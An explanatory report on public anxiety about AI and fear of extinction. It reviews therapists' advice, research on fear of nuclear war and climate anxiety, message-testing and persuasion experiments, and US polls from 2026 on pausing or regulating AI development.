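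We can't tell from these reports how common such worries are. People in therapy are more anxious than average, and journalists writing about AI anxiety look for therapists who have seen it. Counting the therapists who have seen it can also make the worry seem more common than it is. Rachel Wood, a therapist who studies the effects of technology, asked therapists at a workshop in Oregon whether clients brought up existential worries about AI, and about half said yes. If each therapist had seen 50 clients, half of the therapists would have heard the worry from at least one client even if only about 1.4% of all clients had raised it.

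KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI, but the figure comes from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy. It is about half the share of Americans who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

### When does concern become a disorder?

CBS News interviewed two therapists, Jenny and Justin Matthews, who had seen more clients anxious about AI (*How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?*, 2026). Jenny Matthews called concern reasonable and said the question was when it starts "consuming day-to-day" life. Justin Matthews described clients so preoccupied with what might happen that they were no longer present with their friends and families.

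Jo recommends that clinicians also look at the effects of the worry by asking whether the patient sleeps badly, works or studies less well, withdraws from other people, avoids anything to do with AI or has thoughts of suicide. Jo also suggests asking whether the patient can't stop searching for news about AI, and using standard questionnaires to check for anxiety and depression.

Clinicians must also check whether the patient is still in touch with reality. Someone who is certain that an AI is controlling his thoughts may be seriously ill, but believing that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction isn't a symptom, because some of the people who build AI believe it too.

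The effects of worry on a person's life are therefore a better guide than the size of his estimate. The student who lies awake three nights a week may not worry on enough days to meet the criteria for generalised anxiety disorder. But he could reasonably ask for help with his sleep even if every expert agreed with him about AI.

### Does the therapists' advice work?

Some of the advice depends on the fear being exaggerated. In cognitive behavioural therapy, patients learn to notice frightening thoughts, check the evidence for them and look for a more balanced view. In one of Jo's examples, a patient who thinks "AI will completely replace my job" learns to think that AI may take over some tasks but that human judgement will still matter. This could help someone whose fear is stronger than the evidence supports, but for a translator or programmer in late 2026, the frightening thought might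 be more accurate than the balanced one.

Jo also suggests that patients who avoid AI should gradually start using it for simple tasks, such as summarising a document. This makes sense for someone who is afraid of learning to use AI, because she can discover that nothing terrible happens. It makes much less sense for someone who fears extinction, because even years of perfect summaries would not show whether later AI systems will be safe.

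Learning more about AI has the same problem. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association recommends trying free versions of tools such as ChatGPT or Claude, so that AI seems less like a vague threat. Studies have found that people who know more about AI tend to be less anxious about it, but those studies mostly measured the fears covered by the usual questionnaires. Hubinger and Christiano are still worried, though they know more about AI than almost anyone.

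Acceptance and commitment therapy may suit fear of extinction better because it doesn't require the fear to be wrong. Patients practise noticing a thought as a thought ("I am having the thought that AI will kill us") and then do something they care about while still feeling anxious. The student could keep believing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction and still spend the evening with his friends.

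Much of the other advice is about habits. Jo suggests choosing a few reliable sources of news about AI, limiting the time spent on them and not checking them before bed. Justin Matthews told CBS News that people should look into AI if they are curious but not if they are afraid. This is hard to follow for someone who is both, and it could stop a frightened person from learning that she has misunderstood the danger. Reading about AI for an hour on Saturday, when she is calm, would be a reasonable compromise.

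Jenny Matthews recommends that people who have panic with physical symptoms, such as a tight chest, name five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. Therapists also told reporters that people should spend time outdoors, see friends in person and concentrate on what they can control. The mother in New Hampshire said it helped when her therapist reminded her that some things were beyond her control. She also uses an app to contact elected officials about regulating AI.

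All this advice is sensible for anxious people in general, but there is hardly any evidence on how well it works for worry about AI. Jo found few studies of treatments for AI anxiety and calls for more. No trial appears to have tested a treatment for fear of extinction from AI.

The advice about news would be easy to test. Researchers could find people who read about AI every day and worry about it, randomly ask half of them to stop reading about it for a month, and compare the two groups' worry, mood and sleep. If the group asked to stop worried less but slept no better, their worry about AI was probably not what had been keeping them awake.

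## What did fear of nuclear war and climate change do to people?

Researchers don't yet know what years of worrying about AI do to people, but they have followed people who feared nuclear war and climate change. Like extinction from AI, both are dangers that could ruin everyone's future and that one person can do little to prevent.

### Children and the bomb

In the 1980s, researchers in several countries surveyed children and teenagers and found that fear of nuclear war was common, especially among girls.

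Critics objected that some of the questions were leading. One early American questionnaire asked students whether nuclear advances had affected their plans for marriage and children. A 15-year-old who had never connected the two could learn from the question that other people did, and may have thought "yes" was the more thoughtful answer. Polls that ask people how concerned they are about extinction from AI have a similar problem. Pollsters can avoid it by first asking people to list their own fears, as the Existential Risk Observatory does with causes of extinction.

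Early findings were also mixed on whether the fear did harm. Several studies found that frightened teenagers were more distressed, while one researcher argued that worry about nuclear war was associated with good mental health. All of the studies measured fear and distress at the same time, so they couldn't show which came first.

Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004), in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, followed Finnish teenagers for about five years. In the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991, 1,493 students at ten high schools reported how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Forty-seven percent agreed to a follow-up, and 92% of those returned a second questionnaire in 1995. It covered recent strain, low mood, anxiety and sleeplessness, and the researchers counted a score of 5 or more out of 36 as a likely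 mental disorder. They excluded 23 people who had used mental health services by the end of 1991. The table gives the results for the remaining 626.

| Fear of nuclear war before the Gulf War | People | Likely disorder in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% |

Anxious teenagers fear many things, so the researchers adjusted for general anxiety and for immature ways of dealing with stress, such as denial. After this adjustment, the odds of a disorder were about twice as high for people who had feared nuclear war every week as for those who never had (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.21). The odds are the number of people who have a disorder divided by the number who don't. For people who had feared nuclear war less often, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

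Among weekly worriers, 42% had a likely disorder. The odds ratio of 2.01 implies a rate of about 26% among similar people who never feared nuclear war. That difference is smaller than the twofold risk Poikolainen and colleagues describe, because doubling the odds of something common doesn't double the risk. Even if fear caused the whole difference, it would explain only about 22 of the 194 likely disorders in the study.

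General anxiety mattered more. In 1995, 51% of the most anxious group had a likely disorder, compared with 13% of the least anxious. The researchers also didn't use the 1995 questionnaire at the start of the study, so some of the frightened students may already have had symptoms without seeking help. Despite the paper's title, Poikolainen and colleagues accept that frequent fear may only be a sign of an underlying vulnerability.

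Fear of nuclear war returned when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. About three weeks later, *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults. Those who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have probable depression (an odds ratio of 1.22) and probable anxiety (1.54). The odds ratios for fear of conventional war were slightly higher, at 1.25 and 1.66. Although nuclear war could kill far more people, fear of it doesn't seem to have been linked to worse mental health than fear of conventional war.

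Some people responded to the fear of nuclear war by preparing for it. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* reports that nearly a quarter of the Czech university students sampled had taken steps such as finding the nearest bomb shelter or stockpiling food. People who fear extinction from AI have no obvious equivalent steps to take.

### Ten thousand young people

The best-known survey of climate anxiety, *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in May and June 2021, with 1,000 in each of ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% said it made them think humanity was doomed, and 39% were hesitant to have children. More than 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives.

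Respondents could answer most of these questions only with "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say". A student who had one bad evening after a documentary and a student who could no longer study might both answer "yes". Hickman and colleagues also didn't measure mental health, and they acknowledge that the survey can't show whether climate anxiety affects it.

Some people may have tended to agree with whatever the survey asked. Worry had a correlation of only 0.22 with harm to daily life, and feeling *reassured* by governments' action on the climate had almost the same correlation (0.21), although reassured people would be expected to report less harm. Differences between countries may partly explain this. Indians reported the most reassurance of any nationality, and 74% of them reported harm to their daily lives, compared with 26% of Americans. That gap may partly reflect differences in exposure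 to heat and floods, and partly differences in how people answer surveys.

### Does climate worry go with poor mental health?

For *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*, Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries, mostly university students. They measured wellbeing and asked how calm, tense, relaxed, anxious, peaceful, worried or terrified people felt about climate change. People who were more anxious about climate change had lower wellbeing in 31 of the 32 countries. On average, people who scored one point higher for climate anxiety, on a scale from 1 to 5, scored about a quarter of a point lower for wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 5.

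Part of this link comes from overlap between the questionnaires. On the wellbeing scale, people report whether they have felt "calm and relaxed" lately, and on the climate scale, they report whether they feel calm and relaxed about climate change. Someone who is rarely calm about anything will score badly on both.

Direct experience seemed to matter less than other people's feelings. Climate anxiety was strongly linked to having worried friends and family, but had no clear link to recent flooding in a person's area. People who often read or heard about the effects of climate change were also more anxious, but reading about solutions made no difference. This suggests that fear of a danger can spread widely before most people have experienced it, as with extinction from AI.

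A smaller study, *My Worries Are Rational, Climate Change Is Not* (Verplanken and Roy, 2013), reached a more cheerful conclusion. It tested the accusation that people who constantly worry about the environment are mentally unstable. Verplanken and Roy asked 132 people, mostly students, to list their environmental worries and rate how habitual these were, for example whether the thoughts started before they noticed. Habitual worriers did more for the environment, such as recycling and saving energy (a correlation of 0.37). But habitual ecological worry had almost no correlation (−0.05) with *pathological worry*, the overwhelming worry about everything that is typical of generalised anxiety disorder.

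With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.13. The volunteers also found the survey on university websites, and people overwhelmed by their worries may have been less likely to take part.

Newer reviews find a clearer link with poor mental health. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions* reports that eco-anxiety in young adults has an average correlation of 0.34 with general anxiety (33 studies) and 0.29 with depression (21 studies). The German study found the same correlation of 0.34 between AI anxiety and general anxiety.

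These averages come from studies with widely differing results. *The psychosocial impact of climate change*, which pools results from earlier reviews, gives an average correlation of 0.37 between climate anxiety and depressive symptoms, but estimates that a new study could find a correlation anywhere from 0.14 to 0.61.

Differences in how studies define climate anxiety probably explain much of this variation. One widely used scale measures whether thinking about climate change makes it hard to sleep, concentrate or socialise. These are also symptoms of depression and anxiety, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. Ogunbode and colleagues note that earlier studies of worry alone, such as Verplanken and Roy's, tended to find no meaningful link with mental health.

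### Following people over time

Sciberras and Fernando (2022) used data on 2,244 Australians who rated their worry about climate change four times between the ages of 10 and 19. Thirteen percent were highly worried throughout, and at 18 or 19 they had more symptoms of depression than people whose worry had stayed moderate, while people whose worry had grown over the years did not. A teenager who starts worrying about the climate as she learns more about it may be at lower risk of depression than a child who stays very worried from the age of 10. But lasting worry about the climate could also be a sign that a child worries about everything.

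*Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?* (Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith, 2025) had better information about people's earlier lives because it used a British study that has followed participants since before birth. At about 30, participants said how concerned they were about climate change, and roughly two years later they answered questions about depression and anxiety.

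Average depression scores, out of 30, were 8.3 for people with little or no concern, 8.0 for the somewhat concerned and 8.6 for the very concerned. After the researchers adjusted for earlier mental health, personality, income and other factors, concern made almost no difference to later depression, anxiety or wellbeing. Many participants missed at least one questionnaire, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. The study could have failed to detect a small effect, but probably not one larger than about 1.5 points on the depression scale.

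Major-Smith and colleagues stress that they measured concern, not anxiety. Eighty-eight percent of their participants were at least somewhat concerned, and most of them probably thought about the climate only occasionally, as Ruth thinks about AI. The Finnish study measured how often people felt afraid, and found a clear increase in later disorders only among those who were afraid every week.

Gordon, Bower and colleagues (2026) found a different result for distress than for concern in *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*. They surveyed 323 people aged about 20 in 2020, after Australia's worst wildfire season, and again in 2021. A person who scored 10 points higher for climate distress, on a scale from 0 to 36, scored about 1.1 points higher for depression and 1.0 higher for stress, each on a scale from 0 to 42. Climate distress had no clear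 link with anxiety or sleep.

Even this small link is uncertain. The distress scale includes questions about whether climate change makes people feel "depressed", "hopeless" and "stressed", so it overlaps with the symptoms it was compared with. The main analysis also used distress and symptoms from the same survey rounds, so it can't show which came first. A further check found no sign that poor mental health in 2020 led to more climate distress in 2021, but with only 323 people it could easily have missed such an effect. About half the sample already had at least moderate symptoms of depression, and everyone was living through the pandemic.

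Results from other countries are also mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes a New Zealand study in which greater concern about the climate predicted a rise in distress over the following year. In a study of 11 European countries that Major-Smith and colleagues discuss, climate worry had a small link with anxiety but little with depression or sleep, and there was hardly any link among the British participants. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, a 2026 review of 51 studies, could not establish whether worry harms young people's mental health or poor mental health makes them worry.

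Concern about a global danger therefore seems harmless for most people, but frequent fear may be a cause or a symptom of poor mental health. How often a friend thinks about the danger is a better sign of whether she is at risk than how serious she thinks it is.

### Three ways of coping

People who worry equally about the climate can cope with the worry very differently. The psychologist Maria Ojala has studied three ways of coping. In *How do children cope with global climate change?* (2012), she asked 293 Swedish 12-year-olds what they did or thought when reminded of climate change. The table gives an example of each way of coping and its correlations with the children's behaviour and feelings.

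| Way of coping | Example | Green behaviour | Anxious or low mood | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the problem | "I think about what I myself can do" | 0.70 | 0.19 | No clear link |
| Finding meaning | "Even though it is a big problem, one has to have hope" | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Playing it down | "I think that the problem is exaggerated" | −0.38 | −0.16 | No clear link |

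Children who focused on what they could do did more for the environment but felt somewhat worse. Those who played the problem down felt slightly better but did less. Finding meaning was the only way of coping associated with both better mood and more action. This approach includes hope, trust in other people and noticing signs of progress, such as more people taking the problem seriously.

The 0.70 is probably too high because the two scales partly measured the same thing. "Acting on the problem" included talking to family and friends about what to do, and the measure of green behaviour included trying to influence friends.

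Acting on the problem may make children feel worse because looking for solutions makes them worry more. When Ojala compared children who were equally worried about the climate, the link between acting and low mood disappeared. But an anxious child may instead worry about the climate first and then look for something to do about it. Ojala cites studies in which worry about nuclear war partly reflected a general tendency to feel bad.

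Finding meaning also seemed to protect the children who focused most on solutions. Among children who rarely found meaning, those who focused more on solutions felt clearly worse than the rest, but among children who often did, they felt about the same as the rest. Optimism about the climate made a similar difference.

*Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents* (Ojala, 2013) found the same three ways of coping among 321 Swedish teenagers, with similar links to behaviour. Ojala's (2025) summary of this research still associates acting on the problem with more engagement and lower wellbeing. These studies were mostly questionnaires that measured everyone once. Happy children may find it easier to be hopeful, so teaching a child to look for meaning might not make them happier.

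Ojala counted statements such as "Nothing serious will happen during my lifetime" as playing the problem down. Many people might say the same about AI. A person might say it to calm herself, or because she is 85 and has looked at the forecasts, and questionnaire answers don't show which reason applies. If she is trying to calm herself, the Swedish results suggest that this may work but that she will be less likely to do anything about the danger.

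Finding meaning may be harder with AI. Ojala's scale includes trust that scientists will find a solution, but some of the scientists working on AI's risks are the ones giving the warnings. A worried person could still take comfort from the number of people now working on the problem, but anyone whose hope depends on believing the experts are calm will lose it when they read what those experts say.

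People in therapy for climate distress can apparently feel better without deciding that the danger is exaggerated. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* reports interviews with people who had completed online therapy. One still thought about the climate often but no longer felt "this sort of doomsday panic". A person with a well-founded fear of AI would want the same result, although interviews with patients can't show how much of the improvement came from the therapy.

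### Does acting together help?

In her first studies, done before the school climate strikes began in 2018, Ojala asked children mainly about what they could do themselves. A 12-year-old who thinks she has to fix the climate by recycling has given herself an impossible task. Acting with other people might feel different, because they share the work and keep her company.

Evidence is mixed on whether taking action protects the mental health of people worried about climate change. Major-Smith and colleagues cite an earlier study in which climate anxiety was less strongly linked to poor mental health among people who took part in collective action. In their own British data, taking more individual actions, such as flying less or eating less meat, didn't protect concerned people. The very concerned people who took the most actions had slightly higher depression scores, though this could be chance.

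Activists, however, are often more worried than other people. In *Hope, Coping and Eco-Anxiety*, a survey of 46 young Australians, members of environmental groups rated how often they felt worried about climate change at 3.76 on average, where 4 means "almost always", compared with 2.76 for non-members. In interviews for *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change*, young people who saw themselves as activists seemed more likely to describe symptoms of anxiety. A 16-year-old American remembered believing in middle school that she would die within a few years if she didn't become vegan.

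Neither study shows that activism wears people out, because worried people have more reason to join a group. The 16-year-old's dread also seems to have come from her belief about the danger and her responsibility for it. Campaigning with others might have relieved that dread. To find out, researchers could offer worried people places in a local group, assign the places at random if there are too few, and compare everyone's mood six months later.

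Whether action helps may also depend on whether people think it works. In Gordon and colleagues' survey, about 72% of the young Australians didn't believe their actions were making a difference to climate change, and "powerless" was one of the feelings they reported most strongly. More altruistic people were also more distressed, although altruism usually goes with better wellbeing. Gordon and colleagues suggest that wanting to help may add to distress when people feel they can't.

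Where people live also affects which kinds of action are open to them, and advice to join a protest is useless to a worried person in a country where protesting is dangerous. Ogunbode and colleagues found that more anxious people behaved in more environmentally friendly ways in about three-quarters of the 32 countries, but were more likely to have joined a climate protest in only 12. Only 0.4% of Chinese respondents had attended one in the past year, compared with 35% in the Netherlands.

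### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI shares different features with each of the older dangers.

| Feature | Nuclear war | Climate change | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Could kill millions within hours | Mostly gradual | Could be sudden or gradual |
| Main uncertainty | Whether leaders will use the weapons | How bad it will get, and where | Whether and when such AI will exist, and whether people can control it |
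| What one person can do | Vote, campaign, prepare a shelter | Vote, campaign, cut her own emissions | Vote, campaign, perhaps work on AI safety |
| Everyday reminders | Few outside a crisis | Heat, fires and floods | AI at work, at school and on the phone |

Nuclear war is a better comparison than climate change for someone who fears a sudden end. In 1990, a Finnish teenager who worried about missiles had no more control over them than Ruth has over AI companies. But everyone knew that nuclear weapons existed and could destroy cities. A person who fears AI has to decide how far to believe experts who disagree, and that uncertainty could make her more anxious or more hopeful.

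Climate change is the better comparison for a fear that lasts for years and that people encounter mostly through the news. But people worried about climate change can do small things about it every day, even if each achieves very little. The closest equivalent with AI would be refusing to use a chatbot, and someone who did that could lose their job.

Fear of AI differs from both older fears because many people who fear AI also use it, like it or compete with it for work. If an office worker becomes depressed, researchers would have to separate the effects of her fear of extinction from those of her fear of unemployment. The Finnish researchers didn't have this problem, because nuclear weapons didn't threaten to replace people at work.

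The older research is also mostly about teenagers and students. The Finnish researchers note that fear of nuclear war tends to fade as people grow up, so we may learn little about Ruth's fear from a 17-year-old's. Most of these studies also didn't include questions specifically about extinction. Even "humanity is doomed", the wording Hickman and colleagues used, could mean a long decline.

The difference between occasional concern and frequent fear is the finding most likely to apply to AI, because it depends less on the details of the danger. If it does apply, the warnings of September 2026 probably did little harm to most people who told pollsters they were concerned. The student who lies awake three nights a week is more like the Finns who feared nuclear war every week. Even if his worry raised his risk of a mental disorder as much as theirs might have, he would probably still be well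 five years later.

His fear may not fade the way theirs could. Within a year of the Finnish survey, the Gulf War had ended without the use of nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had collapsed. AI is still becoming more capable, so he may have new reasons to worry every few months.

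## Does worry lead people to support action on AI?

Worry about AI might be worth some distress if it leads people to demand that governments make AI safer. People might also demand more when they think advanced AI is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 by giving people different dates for its arrival.

### Telling people that AI will come sooner

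In an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into a control group and three other groups, each of which read a different forecast of when "transformative AI" would cause job losses: 2026, 2030 or 2060. Everyone then said how worried they were about job losses and whether they supported three policies: a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation, and public money for retraining workers.

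| Comparison | Concern about job losses | Support for the three policies |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier dates against later ones | No general increase | No general increase |
| Any forecast against none | Slight increase | No change |

The forecasts also made little difference to when people themselves expected AI to reach that point.

Each group had about 610 people. If about half of people supported a basic income, chance alone would rarely make two groups differ by more than about 5.6 percentage points. So the experiment could have missed a small effect of the date, but probably not one of ten points. Combining the three forecast groups makes smaller effects easier to detect, which may be why only that comparison showed a rise in concern.

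People may not have believed the forecast they read. In early 2024, the claim that AI would take people's jobs by 2026 may have sounded absurd, and those who dismissed it had no reason to change their other views. If so, Menon and Zhang measured the effect of reading an early date, which could be much weaker than the effect of believing it.

People's views on a basic income also depend on what they think about taxes, work and fairness, and slightly more worry about jobs may not change them. Support for such policies can also rise without any rise in worry. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, some of whom used generative AI. Those who used it didn't feel more at risk and liked the technology better afterwards, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

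It is unclear whether Menon and Zhang would get the same result today. Their earliest date has nearly passed, so they would need new dates. More Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and well-known people inside the AI companies forecast early dates. Someone who has read about such forecasts for weeks might react more strongly than someone who read one short text in 2024. But Menon and Zhang note that their result agrees with a larger body of research, in which making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it.

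All three policies were also about unemployment. Someone who became convinced that AI would kill everyone by 2030 would have no particular reason to want more job retraining. So the experiment can't show whether an earlier date would make people more likely to support a pause in AI development.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from other harms?

Some critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. They add that this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than the products they sell now.

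Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing quality similar across topics.

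The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
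| Impact of immediate harm if it happens (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Only the −0.42 result supports the critics, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of these would seem to be confirmed even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the only clear change in ratings of immediate harm was a small increase. Reading about extinction may make people slightly more worried about AI in general.

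People in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. Opinion after the warnings of September 2026 looks similar. After two weeks of news about extinction, 52% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

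But critics who talk about distraction often mean governments and funders, which have limited money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, makes this point. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but considers it an open question whether talk of extinction affects which problems regulators work on. Investigating two problems at once is harder for a small government agency than worrying about both is for a member of the public.

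Some of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with extinction headlines also measured whether people would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, and whether they supported various AI policies. Those results could have shown whether the headlines lead to action, but the main article doesn't report them.

### Which messages people find compelling

In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested which warnings would make Americans most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations.

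They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of 1,063 respondents completed 15 rounds. In each round, the respondent saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, prevents people from giving every message top marks, as they often can on an ordinary rating scale.

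Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were third, with a modest score. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, with existential risk ranking last.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

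Respondents could only compare the 18 messages with one another, so the test doesn't show whether any of them would lead people to act. Messages about jobs, the winning theme, may not do so, because people in the researchers' focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the subject as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One message about mental health, in which AI is a good therapist until it makes the speaker doubt what is real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average score below zero. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Different messages about extinction could have done better too. The themes also overlap, since an AI-designed disease is a weapon of mass destruction and could kill everyone.

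The researchers also cite Google searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the well-known warnings of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides involving chatbots. They conclude that extinction is the wrong subject for a public campaign.

The events of September 2026 make that conclusion less convincing, because Jacob Coxon's warning was about extinction and it received enormous attention. Who gives a warning may matter as much as its subject, and none of the test's respondents heard one from a researcher who had just quit a job at a leading AI company.

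### An evening at Harvard

People who hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction at length may react differently from people who read a single sentence about it. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward.

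Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
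| Average estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The rise in the median makes the event seem more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose by about six points, and 61% of people didn't change their estimate.

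The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The experts may have heard the arguments before, or they may have found Kestin's objections more convincing than the others did, but ten people are too few to tell.

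People who attend a talk about a book with that title are probably interested in the danger already. Before the event, this audience put the risk at 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group, and Soares helped to evaluate his own talk. Some people may also have felt they ought to agree more after listening for an hour.

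Even so, the answers before the event show that people can want governments to prevent extinction without thinking it likely. Only 57% of the audience put the risk at 40% or more, but 93% thought reducing it should be a global priority, so at least 36% must have held that view while putting the risk below 40%.

Agreeing that something should be a priority takes no effort. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people went on to do anything, or what they thought a month later.

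### What Americans wanted in autumn 2026

In polls taken after Coxon's warning, many more Americans wanted AI companies to slow down than wanted them to continue at the same speed.

| Poll (September 2026) | Wanted less or slower development | Wanted it to continue or speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 48% pause | 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | 14% same pace, 5% faster |
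| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | 64% "too fast" | 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

The lower two figures in the Quinnipiac row come from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report on the poll. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that autumn, 55% called a slowdown a good thing.

Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In the Politico poll, people could choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing for its benefits, according to The Express Tribune. When Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, only 30% chose to stop. Many people who choose a pause may therefore want slower progress. CBS News found the same preference that week. Very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

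People agreed even more widely about rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought guardrails for AI were important, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Such a requirement would go further than the voluntary measures, including outside evaluations, that President Trump and about 20 technology executives agreed on around the same time.

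"Guardrails" are easier to support than any particular law, because each respondent can imagine the rules she would like. El Balad reports that 81% put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. These answers are compatible only if the United States can adopt safety rules without losing its lead. If voters had to choose between the two, support for guardrails might fall below 86%.

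Opinion in other Western countries was similar. In each of the six countries Politico polled, 45% to 51% of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 30% to 40% wanted it to continue, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

The September warnings didn't create this support. In 2023, 72% of American voters already wanted to slow down AI and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In January 2025, Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that 73% wanted mandatory safety measures, along with government approval before companies released advanced AI. If the only choice was between banning more powerful AI and having no regulation, 48% preferred the ban and 18% no regulation. (YouGov conducted the 2023 poll for the AI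 Policy Institute, a think tank that favours such rules, and the institute conducted the 2025 poll itself, for Transformer.)

The warnings may still have increased support for regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, six points more than in December 2025. Ten months passed between the polls, so many other events could have caused the rise. Just before the November elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed letting companies build superintelligence.

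### Do worried people want more?

Most Americans are concerned about AI and most want more rules for it, but the two groups could overlap only partly. Pollsters could easily check this by reporting support for a pause separately for people who are and aren't concerned about extinction. The published results of these polls don't include that breakdown.

The overall percentages are enough to work out the minimum support among concerned and unconcerned people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 25% of Americans weren't concerned about a threat to human survival, and 14% either opposed independent safety standards or had no opinion. Even if that 14% were all unconcerned, another 11% were unconcerned but supported the standards. So at least 44% of unconcerned people (11 out of 25) wanted them. By the same reasoning, at least 81% of concerned people did. Concern could make a large difference to support or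 none, but many people clearly want safety standards for other reasons, such as fraud, privacy or jobs.

If a poll did find that people concerned about AI were more likely to support a pause, party loyalty might explain the link, since Democrats are both more concerned and more in favour of slowing down. The Blaze reports that 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters in the Politico poll wanted a pause. Among AP-NORC's respondents, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

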